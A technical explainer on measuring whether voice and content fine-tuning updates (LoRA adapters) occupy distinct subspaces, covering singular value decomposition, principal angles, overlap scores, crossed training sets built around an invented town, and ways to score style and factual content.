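# Measuring whether two fine-tuning updates occupy distinct subspaces

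## What would it mean for two fine-tuning updates to be distinct?

Fine-tuning is extra training that changes the numbers inside a finished language model to adapt it to a narrower purpose, such as answering legal questions or writing like a particular novelist. Two fine-tunes of one model give two sets of changes to the same numbers. Comparing these sets geometrically can show whether they point the same way or occupy separate parts of the space of possible changes. A natural pair to compare is a fine-tune that teaches a voice (how the model writes) and one that teaches content (what the model asserts).

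The answer matters to people who merge several fine-tunes into one model, because conflicting changes can degrade the result, a problem that *LoRI* (2025) is designed to reduce. It also matters to anyone who wants a model to imitate an author's style without copying their facts and plots, which is the goal of *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Finally, it bears on whether training a model to sound different also changes its beliefs.

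### What fine-tuning changes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The numbers that it computes between input and output are its activations. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector for a token the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the layers so far have added. In their vocabulary each layer "reads" from the stream through a linear map, does some computation, and "writes" by adding its result back in. What a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can pass information along in different parts of it. (This picture ignores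 layer normalization, a rescaling step before each read.)

A weight matrix W is a grid of numbers that turns an input activation x into an output activation h = Wx. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, with the weights given by one row of W. If fine-tuning changes W to W′, the update is ΔW = W′ − W, and the fine-tuned layer computes h = Wx + ΔWx, the old output plus a correction. A model has many weight matrices, so a fine-tune is a collection of ΔWs, one for each matrix that training changed.

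Storing a full-sized collection of weights for every fine-tune takes a lot of space. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which leaves W frozen and builds the update from two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. A is r × d_in and B is d_out × r, where d_in and d_out are the lengths of the input x and the output h, and r is far smaller than either. A maps the input to r numbers, and B maps those numbers to the output. The pair is called an adapter, and r is its rank, the number of independent directions the update can use. On GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 entries, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Swapping adapters only requires subtracting BA and adding the new adapter's product, B′A′.

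The rows of A are the directions an update reads from, called its input side, and the columns of B are the directions it writes to, called its output side. For example, let A be the single row (1, 0, 0) and B the single column (0, 2). This adapter reads only the first of three input numbers and adds twice its value to the second of two output numbers.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect at first. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, found that A stays close to its random start while B changes a great deal, so two adapters' A matrices can look alike merely because they started from the same random numbers.

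### Subspaces, projection and the singular value decomposition

A subspace is everything one can reach by combining a few chosen directions. In a room, one direction gives a line and two give a plane, such as the floor. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one is at right angles to every vector in the other, as with a flagpole and the floor. A wall and the floor are perpendicular in the everyday sense, but they aren't orthogonal subspaces because they share the line where they meet. Two planes can't be orthogonal in three dimensions. A stream of 4,096 dimensions has room for 512 mutually orthogonal subspaces of eight dimensions each, so it is at least possible for many adapters to occupy orthogonal subspaces.

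When a light is directly overhead, the shadow of a leaning pole is the pole's projection onto the floor. Subtracting the shadow from the pole leaves only the upright part, and this subtraction is called projecting the floor out. In symbols, if the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, the projection of x onto that subspace is VVᵀx. Projecting the subspace out leaves (I − VVᵀ)x, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

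The singular value decomposition finds the directions along which a matrix acts most strongly. The inputs of length one form the surface of a ball, which the matrix stretches into an ellipsoid that is flat in any direction the matrix cannot reach. The decomposition, written ΔW = UΣVᵀ, gives the directions of the ellipsoid's axes from longest to shortest (the columns of U), the input direction that the matrix sends to each axis (the columns of V), and the amount of stretch along each axis (the singular values, held in Σ). The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so an adapter with r = 8 has at most eight of them. Doubling A and halving B leaves ΔW unchanged, so the size of the entries in A alone means little. The decomposition removes this ambiguity because it depends only on ΔW.

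Wang and colleagues apply these tools to style. They train an adapter on content, take the k input directions with the largest singular values, and project those directions out of the activations while they train a second adapter on the authors' own prose. Most pairs of subspaces are neither orthogonal nor identical, so comparing two finished updates also requires principal angles, which measure how closely two subspaces align. They are found by pairing the closest directions of the two subspaces in turn.

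### Voice and content

Port Ennis is an invented town with a lighthouse and a ferry. Here are two invented facts about it in two voices.

| | The lighthouse | The ferry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain voice | The Port Ennis lighthouse opened in 1871. | The Port Ennis ferry runs only on Tuesdays. |
| Chatty voice | Oh, the old light at Port Ennis? Been winking at sailors since 1871, bless it. | Fancy the Port Ennis ferry? Tuesdays or nothing, my friend! |

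A voice update comes from training meant to change the voice while keeping the fact, which corresponds to moving down a column. A content update comes from training meant to change the fact while keeping the voice, which corresponds to moving along a row.

Wang and colleagues define the same split with probabilities. The content of an author a is a distribution C_a over what the author tends to write about, and the style is a distribution S_a(t | c) over the texts t that the author might produce to express a given content c. Nobody observes either distribution alone, because the author's published text follows the mixture T_a(t) = ∫ S_a(t | c) dC_a(c). A model fine-tuned on an author's sea stories therefore learns to write about storms as well as to imitate the author's style.

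The review *Text Style Transfer* (2020) counts word choice, sentence structure, figurative language and the arrangement of sentences as style, and the subject matter or argument as content. *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?* (2018) proposes a strict test, under which style is separate from meaning only if any meaning can appear in any style. The Port Ennis table passes this test, but a lot of ordinary writing doesn't.

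Word choice is the least difficult to separate from content. "The old light" and "the lighthouse" can refer to the same building, but replacing "rebels" with "freedom fighters" adds a judgement. Topic preference is harder. Wang and colleagues count an author's habitual subjects as content, whereas the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *The Status of Style* (1975), held that some notable features of style are features of what a writer says, not how. Opinions are probably the hardest. Researchers have often treated sentiment as a style, but turning a positive restaurant review into a negative one changes its claims. The survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) takes that loss of content as evidence against the assumption that style and content vary independently, and adds that the field has no agreed definition of style.

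Wang and colleagues have a language model rewrite each passage as neutral statements, turning each opinion into a fact about the person who holds it. In their example, from a novel by Edward Phillips Oppenheim, a character's remark about a girl named Jeanne becomes a statement that the Princess noted Jeanne's development. The rule is sensible, but the rewrite keeps the novel's phrase "in a remarkable manner" word for word, so some of the novel's voice remains in the neutral data.

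The geometry depends on where one draws the border between voice and content. If opinions count as voice, a voice update has to change some of what the model asserts, and it may overlap with a content update because of the definition alone.

### Four claims that "distinct" can make

Someone who reports that a voice update and a content update are distinct could mean any of four things.

Most simply, two updates can be distinct in location, meaning that they change different layers or different matrices within a layer. This is easy to check and easy to produce by accident, because the experimenter decides where the adapters go. Wang and colleagues, for example, attach theirs only to certain matrices in the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Distinct location is only weak evidence that the updates are independent, because every layer works on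 the same residual stream, so an adapter in layer 5 changes the input to layer 20.

Two updates are distinct in subspace when they change the same matrix but span orthogonal subspaces. The input and output sides need separate checks because two adapters can read from the same direction but write to orthogonal ones. The check is appealing largely because it needs only the weights and doesn't require running text through the model.

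To be distinct in activation, the two updates must move the model's activations in different directions on the same input. This depends on the text as well as the weights. A later layer can map two orthogonal changes onto a single direction. Also, if the voice adapter responds to one input direction and the content adapter to an orthogonal one, but passages that are strong in one direction are nearly always strong in the other, both adapters will respond to the same passages. Wang and colleagues use a version of this argument to support projecting activations instead of constraining weights, because orthogonal weight updates do not keep a style adapter away from directions that correlate with content in real inputs.

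Last, updates are distinct in behaviour if one can add, remove or rescale either of them without altering what the other does. The nearest formal definition is weight disentanglement, which *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) introduced. In the form that Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, give, f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ on input x, θ₀ is the original weights, τ_t is the whole update for task t, and D_t is the set of inputs that belong to that task. For any scaling factors α_t, the definition requires

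f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_t τ_t) = f(x; θ₀ + α_i τ_i) whenever x is in D_i,

and it requires the original output f(x; θ₀) for inputs that belong to no task. On task i's inputs, in other words, only task i's update has any effect.

That suits tasks whose inputs can be separated, such as recognising cars and recognising handwritten digits, the example Liu and colleagues use. It needs changing for voice and content, because every answer has both, so there is no set of prompts on which only the voice update should count. A usable version has to score both voice and content on the same prompts, and test whether switching on the voice update changes the content score, and vice versa.

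Two updates can occupy distinct subspaces without being distinct in behaviour, as a matrix with two inputs and two outputs shows. For simplicity, let the original matrix be all zeros and the input be (1, 1). The voice update copies the first input to the first output, h₁, and the content update copies the second input to the second output, h₂. The updates are orthogonal on both the input and output sides. Suppose the rest of the model writes in the chatty voice when h₁ is above ½, and dates the lighthouse to 1871 when h₂ − h₁ is above ½ and otherwise to 1850, as it did before fine-tuning.

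| Active adapters | (h₁, h₂) | Voice | h₂ − h₁ | Date given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | Plain | 0 | 1850 |
| Content | (0, 1) | Plain | 1 | 1871 |
| Voice | (1, 0) | Chatty | −1 | 1850 |
| Both | (1, 1) | Chatty | 0 | 1850 |

Adding the voice adapter erases the new fact. The activation changes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are also at right angles, so the updates are distinct in activation at this layer. They interfere downstream, where a later step projects onto a direction that mixes the two outputs, and inspecting the two ΔWs would not reveal this. Conversely, if two updates share an input direction that real text almost never activates, their overlap is measurable but has almost no effect on behaviour.

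An experiment on image generators is consistent with the toy example. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) merged pairs of adapters, each trained on one visual concept. They made the two contributions exactly orthogonal by using random masks to assign each output coordinate to only one adapter. Viewers judging which images better represented both concepts preferred these merges to merges with ordinary, overlapping random masks 52.7% of the time, which is close to chance. The masks imposed orthogonality after training and also hurt image quality, so the result is weaker evidence about adapters that become orthogonal during training.

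Liu and colleagues offer a reason why orthogonality and independent behaviour might still tend to occur together. They prove, under an approximation that holds for small weight changes, that if a model uses separate internal features for separate tasks, its task updates will be disentangled and the columns of its weight matrices that serve different tasks will be orthogonal. On this account, orthogonality is a result of functional separation and not its direct cause, and the Port Ennis adapters are orthogonal without being functionally separate.

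## How can voice and content be separated in training and scoring?

The training sets should differ only in the thing under test, because nobody can tell from the weights afterwards what caused the updates to overlap or not. Suppose someone trains a voice adapter on long passages from a Victorian travel book and a content adapter on one-line questions and answers about Port Ennis, and finds that the two updates are nearly orthogonal. The differences in voice and content could explain the result, but so could differences in length, layout, spelling or subject. Similarly, if both sets use a layout that is new to the model, both adapters have to learn it, and their updates may share directions that have nothing to do with voice or content.

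### A crossed set of texts

The remaining examples use one model and two main adapters. The voice adapter teaches the model to write in the manner of an invented nineteenth-century naturalist, and the content adapter teaches it facts about Port Ennis. The model's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, and each adapter has rank 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

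Writing every combination of several voices and several sets of facts gives clean training data for both voice and content. Here is one sentence from each combination in a small version, which adds a second invented town, Dunmarrow.

| | Port Ennis, set A | Port Ennis, set B | Dunmarrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | The Port Ennis lighthouse opened in 1871. | The Port Ennis lighthouse opened in 1850. | The Dunmarrow library closes at noon. |
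| Naturalist | The light at Port Ennis was first kindled, I am assured, in 1871. | The light at Port Ennis was first kindled, I am assured, in 1850. | The library at Dunmarrow, I was grieved to discover, shuts its doors at noon. |
| Chatty | Port Ennis? Lovely old light, going since 1871! | Port Ennis? Lovely old light, going since 1850! | Dunmarrow library? Shuts at noon, would you believe it! |

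The two Port Ennis columns are designed to contradict each other. They share a topic and nearly all their wording, so they differ only in their claims. The Dunmarrow column also differs in topic.

Training one adapter per cell gives nine adapters and 36 pairs. Nine pairs share only a voice, nine share only a set of facts, and 18 share neither. Those 18 are the baseline, because any overlap between them comes from what all the runs have in common. Six of the 18 also share the topic of Port Ennis, so the results should list them separately. If the pairs that share a voice overlap more than the baseline, the voice has affected the weights. Each run needs its own random start, since a shared one creates overlap by itself.

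The nine updates also allow some simple accounting. For a given weight matrix, write the update for voice v and fact set f as

ΔW_vf = M + V_v + C_f + R_vf.

M is the average of all nine updates, and it includes what every run had to learn, such as the layout. V_v is the average of the three updates with voice v, minus M, and C_f is the same for fact set f. R_vf is the remainder. If R is large compared with V and C, the naturalist update doesn't really carry over from one fact set to another, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is orthogonal to content. Some of R is noise from the random starts, and seed replicates (second adapters trained on the same data from different starts) show how much. V and C can each have rank up to 144, so a comparison should keep only their leading singular directions.

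Crossed collections by human writers exist but are small. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Haining Wang, 2023) describes one in which 21 undergraduates each wrote on each of six topics in each of six genres. A classifier identified the writer 94% of the time when the topic was absent from its training data, but only 82% of the time when the genre was. Genre therefore needs to stay fixed along with topic.

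Wang and colleagues note the lack of real datasets that express the same content in different published authors' styles. *StyleDistance* (2024) used a language model to generate near-exact paraphrases with controlled variations in style, but Wang and colleagues considered generating such texts infeasible for whole authors because models imitate them poorly. An invented naturalist avoids this problem because the model has no real author to imitate.

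### Training for voice

The usual way to isolate voice is with rewriting pairs. The prompt x is the plain sentence and the target y is the naturalist's version of it. Training minimises

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is the target's t-th token and y_<t is everything before it. The sum runs over the answer only. Because "1871" already stands in the prompt, the model can copy it, and that token adds little to the loss. Most of the pressure falls on "I am assured" and "kindled". If the sum included the prompt, the adapter would also learn to produce plain sentences, along with the facts in them.

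In *AuthorMix*, Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters this way for literary authors with more than 2,000 texts each. A large language model paraphrased every text into neutral prose, and the adapter learned to restore the original. The team checked the paraphrases before using them and found them fairly neutral, with scores of 0.91 for movement away from the author's style and 0.01 for movement towards any of the target authors' styles. The paraphrases scored 0.79 for preserved meaning, where an exact copy scores 1. This gap matters because wherever a paraphrase drops a fact from the original, training teaches the adapter to supply that fact, so it learns content as well as voice.

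Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, built a similar system, InMyStyle, around one person's scientific papers. Three small language models each paraphrased 487 paragraphs, giving 1,461 pairs. Chakravorty also corrupted some paraphrases with stock machine phrasing ("utilize" for "use") or small errors, then trained rank-8 adapters to recover the originals, with loss on the answer only. All three paraphrases of a paragraph went to the same side of the train-test split, so that an adapter could not do well on the test data by recalling a paragraph it had already seen.

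On 219 test pairs, the rewrites stayed close in meaning to their inputs, scoring 0.92 to 0.94 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of semantic similarity. The evidence for voice was much weaker. For models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a classifier gave a probability of 0.51 to 0.53 that the author had written the rewrites, barely above chance. Five language models also rated how machine-written the texts seemed, from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 6.85 for the paraphrases, 5.34 for the rewrites and 3.47 for the author's own paragraphs. Chakravorty concludes that the adapters mainly made the text more natural and did little to recover a personal style.

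Even the 0.51 to 0.53 is hard to interpret. The classifier had learned to tell the author's paragraphs from machine paraphrases, so it may have detected human writing in general. The study also had no unadapted model for comparison.

An adapter of this kind would be a poor subject for a geometric test, because two authors' adapters would both have learned to undo machine paraphrase and could overlap heavily even if the authors write nothing alike. The crossed texts offer a way around this. The inputs can be chatty as often as plain, and a control adapter can learn to rewrite the same facts into another voice, so that both adapters learn to rewrite but only one learns the naturalist's voice.

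### Training for content

To isolate content, one keeps the facts fixed and varies the voice. An adapter trained on "opened in 1871" only in plain sentences can lower its loss by learning to write plain sentences. If each fact appears equally often in many voices, learning any one voice does little to lower the loss. Neutral restatements alone are a weaker safeguard, because it is still possible to identify who wrote a restated text more often than by chance, as Wang and colleagues found. One could also open each prompt with an unrelated passage in the voice that the answer will use, so that the adapter has to supply only the fact. This is the reverse of a rewriting pair, where the prompt supplies the content.

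An adapter has plenty of capacity for this. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, turned entries from DBpedia, a public database, into 21,036 questions and sorted them by whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always, sometimes or never answered correctly. They trained rank-1 adapters on 1 to 3,000 facts from the "never" group. Some runs added one or ten extra items per fact, either paraphrases of the question or facts the model already knew.

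The adapters learned 500 facts almost perfectly. At 3,000 facts, accuracy was 98% when they trained on the new facts alone, 99% when each fact came with ten paraphrases, and 48% when each came with ten facts the model already knew. Pletenev and colleagues attribute the drop to slower learning. A few hundred facts about Port Ennis should fit easily at rank 16.

The adapters also learned unintended behaviors. The original model declined to answer about 15% of the questions, while nearly all the trained models almost never did. With ten new facts and few or no extras, the model defaulted to one answer, the French town of Alençon, in 9,393 cases. In the run with ten facts and no extras, 24.5% of the questions moved to a worse category and only 2.1% to a better one.

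A content update trained on bare questions and answers therefore also changes how readily the model answers, which many people would call part of its voice. The paraphrases in this study don't help separate that change from the content, because they varied the questions but kept the answers in one fixed format. Comparing the set A adapter with the set B adapter does help, because both learn to answer confidently about Port Ennis but learn different answers.

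### Matching the training conditions

Published recipes for adapters vary widely. Wang and colleagues use rank 8 and a learning rate (which scales each training step) of 0.0002, and adapt the attention layers. Pletenev and colleagues use rank 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, and adapt only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. If the naturalist adapter followed one recipe and the Port Ennis adapter the other, they would change different layers merely because of their settings.

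| What to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
| --- | --- |
| Tokens that count towards the loss, and distinct examples | One adapter learns a general habit while the other memorises a few sentences |
| Training steps | One adapter has learned little beyond layout and tone |
| Learning rate | One adapter moves further from its random start, so its input side looks less random |
| Rank | Larger subspaces overlap more by chance |
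| Target layers | There are few or no shared matrices to compare |
| Update norm | The larger update drowns out the smaller when both are active, which looks like interference |

Token counts need some care because the loss is computed only on answers. A rewriting pair may contain 100 tokens, of which only 60 count toward the loss. Two runs can also match in tokens and steps but differ in repetition, if one trains on 100 sentences ten times each and the other trains on 1,000 sentences once each.

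Some evidence supports the worry about steps. When Pletenev and colleagues trained a model on a single fact for ten epochs (passes through the data), refusals fell from 3,189 to 758. The model's general tendency to answer had changed before it had learned much. If the content adapter's training stops at that stage and the voice adapter's continues past it, the comparison will be between voice and a tendency to answer, rather than between voice and content.

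The update norm is the size of ΔW, usually the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It has to include the fixed multiplier α/r that LoRA software applies to BA, where r is the rank and α is a user-chosen setting. Halving the rank without changing α doubles the multiplier.

Matching all six conditions at once is rarely possible. Voice and content losses fall at different speeds, so equal steps at an equal learning rate tend to give updates of different sizes. Multiplying a finished update by a constant changes its singular values but not its directions, so rescaling doesn't change the principal angles. A reasonable compromise is to match steps when comparing geometry and rescale the updates to equal norms when testing behaviour, checking that each adapter still works at its new size. The comparison isn't fair if the content adapter recalls 40% of its facts while the voice adapter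 succeeds nearly every time.

The table is based on the mechanics of training and doesn't show how big each effect is. A low-compute way to measure an effect is to train two seed replicates, change one setting in the second, and see how much their overlap shifts. If doubling the learning rate shifts the overlap as much as changing the voice does, the voice result is weak evidence of an effect specific to voice.

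### Scoring voice and content

Voice and content scores both need a baseline, so the model with no adapter should answer the same prompts as the adapted ones.

An authorship classifier takes a text and returns the probability that a given author wrote it. A style embedding turns a text into a vector, placing texts in similar styles close together. The voice score is the cosine between the output's vector and the average vector of the naturalist's texts. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) compared 40 models on 96 datasets and found that none was best overall. One embedding, LUAR-CRUD, scored 78 out of 100 at retrieving other texts by the same author but only 20 at matching texts by style. Another, StyleDistance, scored 50 at retrieval and 44 at style matching. It's safer to use at least two embeddings, and to avoid scoring with any model that was used to choose the training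 data. Thillainathan and colleagues tuned their system on one embedding and confirmed the result on a different one.

Simple counts can also mislead when features are on different scales. Chakravorty measured nine surface features, including paragraph length and comma rate, and found almost no movement towards the author, but paragraph length, at about 290 words, far outweighed punctuation rates below 0.1.

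Human readers are a limited check on automatic scores. In the evaluation by Thillainathan and colleagues, readers' judgements correlated moderately with the automatic score on meaning (0.47) but very little on style (0.10). The readers also agreed little with each other about style, so it's unclear whether the embedding or the readers caused the low correlation.

Content can be tested by asking "When did the Port Ennis lighthouse open?" and looking for 1871 in the reply. Pletenev and colleagues score answers this way, with a list of accepted aliases. But the naturalist might well write "in the seventy-first year of the century". A search for "1871" would miss that, and the voice adapter would seem to have damaged content when it had only changed the wording. Wang and colleagues instead have a language model judge whether an answer means the same as the correct one.

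Forced choice avoids generated text altogether. One gives the model the start of a sentence and compares the probabilities of two continuations:

m = log p("1871" | prompt) − log p("1850" | prompt).

A positive m means that the model gives 1871 a higher probability than 1850. The two answers should have the same number of tokens, since each extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. The original model may already give one year a higher probability, so the adapter's effect is the change in m when it is switched on. The set B adapter should change m in the opposite direction. Averaging over prompts in several voices also helps. This measure picks up partial learning that a right-or-wrong score would miss, but it can overstate what the adapter has learned. If 1871 has a probability of 2% and 1850 has 0.5%, m is 1.39, yet the model will nearly always give a different answer. Forced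 choice therefore works best together with question answering.

The same method gives a voice score when the two continuations state the same fact, one in the naturalist's voice and one in plain prose. Each continuation's total is divided by its length in tokens.

### When a style score follows the topic

A classifier trained on a naturalist's books about beetles may learn to detect the topic instead of the voice. A content adapter about the insects of Port Ennis would then appear to teach the naturalist's voice, and the voice and content updates would look entangled because the measure is faulty.

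Models that identify authors often rely on content as well as voice. In one experiment from Haining Wang's survey, a classifier based on three-character sequences identified fan fiction authors perfectly. When the experimenters swapped the fictional worlds that the authors wrote about between training and test, its accuracy fell to 44.6%. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022), which the survey also covers, tested whether a model could tell if two Reddit posts had the same author. The measure was AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random same-author pair above a random different-author pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.79 when the posts by different authors could come from anywhere and 0.58 when they came from the same conversation.

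A test set labelled "cross-topic" doesn't guarantee that voice has been separated from content, because topics with different names can still be similar, as *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) argues. On one such benchmark, a model that used only content words reached an AUC of 0.95. Some of that score may reflect real style, since content words include an author's favourite words, but it is a good reason to suspect topic leakage. Function words can vary with topic too. In a corpus of Greek newspaper articles by two writers, four of the ten frequent function words studied did so significantly.

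The crossed texts allow a direct test of whether a classifier follows voice or topic. The classifier is trained on the naturalist writing about Dunmarrow and the chatty voice writing about Port Ennis, then tested with the towns exchanged. It will get nearly everything right if it follows voice and nearly everything wrong if it follows topic. For embeddings, Rivera Soto and colleagues include a test with a distractor. In the simplest version, the embedding must place a naturalist's sentence about the lighthouse closer to a naturalist's sentence about the library than to a chatty sentence about the lighthouse.

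Two further checks are to hide content words and to paraphrase the text. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) reports that hiding many content words during training barely hurt authorship models with enough data, whereas paraphrasing, which keeps the content but changes the style, hurt them badly. A sound voice score should show the same pattern. Names are probably the safest words to hide. In one corpus in Haining Wang's survey, hiding proper nouns raised accuracy on new topics from 70% to 80%, while in another, hiding common nouns cut accuracy from 65% to 50%.

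## How are principal angles and overlap computed from two updates?

Suppose the trained naturalist and Port Ennis adapters both change the same 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Each update writes to a subspace with at most 16 of the 4,096 available dimensions. We can compare the two subspaces using principal angles, which don't depend on the axes chosen to describe them. Each subspace has infinitely many sets of axes, so we can't just match the first direction of one update with the first direction of the other.

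### Principal angles

Take two subspaces of the same dimension, k. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. Let p₁ and q₁ be the unit vectors (vectors of length one) that form it. The second principal angle is again the smallest available, but now the vector from the first subspace has to be perpendicular to p₁ and the vector from the second has to be perpendicular to q₁. The search goes on until there are k pairs. In symbols, as Ye and Lim (2014), in *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, define them,

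cos θᵢ = max pᵀq,

where p is a unit vector in the first subspace perpendicular to p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁, and q is a unit vector in the second perpendicular to q₁, …, qᵢ₋₁.

The angles lie between 0° and 90° and are listed from smallest to largest. The number of 0° angles is the dimension of the two subspaces' intersection. For example, a wall and the floor have principal angles of 0° (along the line where they meet) and 90°.

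One singular value decomposition gives all the angles, so this search is unnecessary. Let the columns of U₁ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the first subspace, and define U₂ the same way for the second. Any unit vector in the first subspace can be written as U₁a, and any unit vector in the second as U₂b, where a and b are unit vectors. Their dot product is aᵀ(U₁ᵀU₂)b, and its largest value is the largest singular value of the k × k matrix U₁ᵀU₂. This is the cosine of the smallest angle, and the remaining singular values are the cosines of the remaining angles.

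In a four-dimensional example with axes e₁ to e₄, the first subspace is the span of e₁ and e₂. The second is the span of v and e₄, where v = cos 30°·e₁ + sin 30°·e₃. Only e₁ and v have a nonzero dot product across the two bases, so U₁ᵀU₂ has the rows (0.866, 0) and (0, 0). Its singular values are 0.866 and 0, so the principal angles are 30° and 90°.

For angles close to zero, the cosine barely changes, so rounding errors in the cosine become large errors in the angle. The subspace_angles function in SciPy, a Python library, computes small angles from their sines instead.

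### From a list of angles to one number

The overlap score is the mean squared cosine:

overlap = (1/k) Σ cos²θᵢ = (1/k) ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²_F.

The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. That sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, so computing the score requires no second decomposition. In the example, the score is (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375. This is the average share of a vector's squared length that remains after projecting it from one subspace onto the other. The share is 0.75 for e₁ and 0 for e₂.

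Within each of U₁ and U₂, the columns must be perpendicular to one another and have unit length. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transformers learn factored representations* that the score otherwise depends on the arbitrary scale and skew of the basis as well as on alignment. For example, doubling one column would quadruple its contribution. They also extend the score to subspaces of unequal dimension by dividing by the smaller dimension, so a score of 1 means the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger.

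Not all papers define "subspace overlap" the same way. Ban and Ji use the score above. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses its square root, so its average of 0.155 corresponds to about 0.024 on the scale above. Likewise, an overlap three times the chance level on the square-root scale is nine times the chance level on the scale above.

Ye and Lim list the Grassmann distance and eight other ways to summarise the angles. The Grassmann distance is the square root of Σθᵢ², the length of the shortest path that rotates one subspace onto the other. They also give a theorem that any distance between subspaces of equal dimension must be a function of the principal angles if it stays the same when both subspaces rotate together. The summaries therefore differ only in which angles they emphasise. Three invented pairs of 16-dimensional subspaces show how much that emphasis can change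 the result.

| Pair | Smallest angle | Largest angle | Grassmann distance | Overlap score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared direction, 15 orthogonal | 0° | 90° | 349° | 0.06 |
| 15 shared directions, one orthogonal | 0° | 90° | 90° | 0.94 |
| All 16 angles equal | 75.5° | 75.5° | 302° | 0.06 |

The smallest angle shows whether two updates share any direction, but it is the same whether they share one direction or 15. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses only this angle to relate the geometry of successive tasks to how much a model forgets of the earlier ones. In its experiments, forgetting was greater when tasks were more separated, the opposite of what one would expect if orthogonality protected them. The paper attributes this to more diverse tasks also being easier to forget. The smallest angle doesn't show how much the rest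 of the subspaces overlapped in these experiments.

The largest angle has the opposite weakness, because a single unmatched direction can push it to 90°. The Grassmann distance uses every angle, but it is harder to interpret than the overlap score, which is a share of squared length. The overlap score also has a simple expected value for random subspaces, k/d, so it is the most convenient single number.

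The overlap score still doesn't show how the alignment is spread across directions. The first and last pairs in the table have the same overlap, but the first shares one direction completely, while the last is slightly aligned in every direction. If the naturalist and Port Ennis adapters looked like the first pair, the shared direction might be something they both had to learn, such as the layout of an answer, and one could examine it separately. So it's worth publishing the 16 angles along with the score.

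Counting dimensions cannot replace principal angles or overlap because it does not measure how close two subspaces are. If the output directions of the two adapters together span 32 dimensions, the adapters share no output direction, but their subspaces can still be close. For example, two lines 10° apart span a plane, just as two perpendicular lines do. In explaining their dimension-counting test, Shai and colleagues mistakenly treat subspaces that meet only at zero as orthogonal, although they also report the overlap score.

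### Why the factors A and B can't be compared directly

An adapter file contains A and B, so it's tempting to flatten the two A matrices into long vectors and take the cosine between them. The trouble is that doubling A and halving B is only one of many ways to change the factors without changing the update. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A).

If R is the negative identity matrix, every entry in A and B changes sign, so the cosine between the old and new A is −1, as it is for B. The update and the model's behaviour stay the same. If R instead swaps two rows of A and the matching columns of B, the cosine can take other values, and the model still doesn't change.

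R does leave the spans alone. The rows of R⁻¹A are combinations of the rows of A, and they span the same subspace, as do the columns of BR and B. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *LoRA-TSD*, use this fact in designing a training method: the small changes to an update that are possible at any point in training depend only on these two spans, whatever factors the adapter happens to store. A comparison should work with the spans too, or with ΔW itself:

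1. Form ΔW₁ = B₁A₁ and ΔW₂ = B₂A₂.
2. Take the singular value decompositions ΔW₁ = U₁Σ₁V₁ᵀ and ΔW₂ = U₂Σ₂V₂ᵀ.
3. For the output side, keep the first k columns of U₁ and U₂. For the input side, keep the first k columns of V₁ and V₂.
4. Take the singular values of U₁ᵀU₂ (or V₁ᵀV₂). They are the cosines of the principal angles, and the mean of their squares is the overlap score.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses this procedure on the input side. It works for full fine-tuning as well.

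For adapters, Pulici and colleagues use a shortcut that avoids building the full matrix. A QR factorisation writes B as Q_B R_B, where the columns of Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors and R_B is a small square matrix. Doing the same for Aᵀ gives

ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ.

The matrix in brackets is only 16 × 16. If its singular value decomposition is PΣQᵀ, the output directions of ΔW are the columns of Q_B P, the input directions are the columns of Q_A Q, and the singular values are the diagonal entries of Σ.

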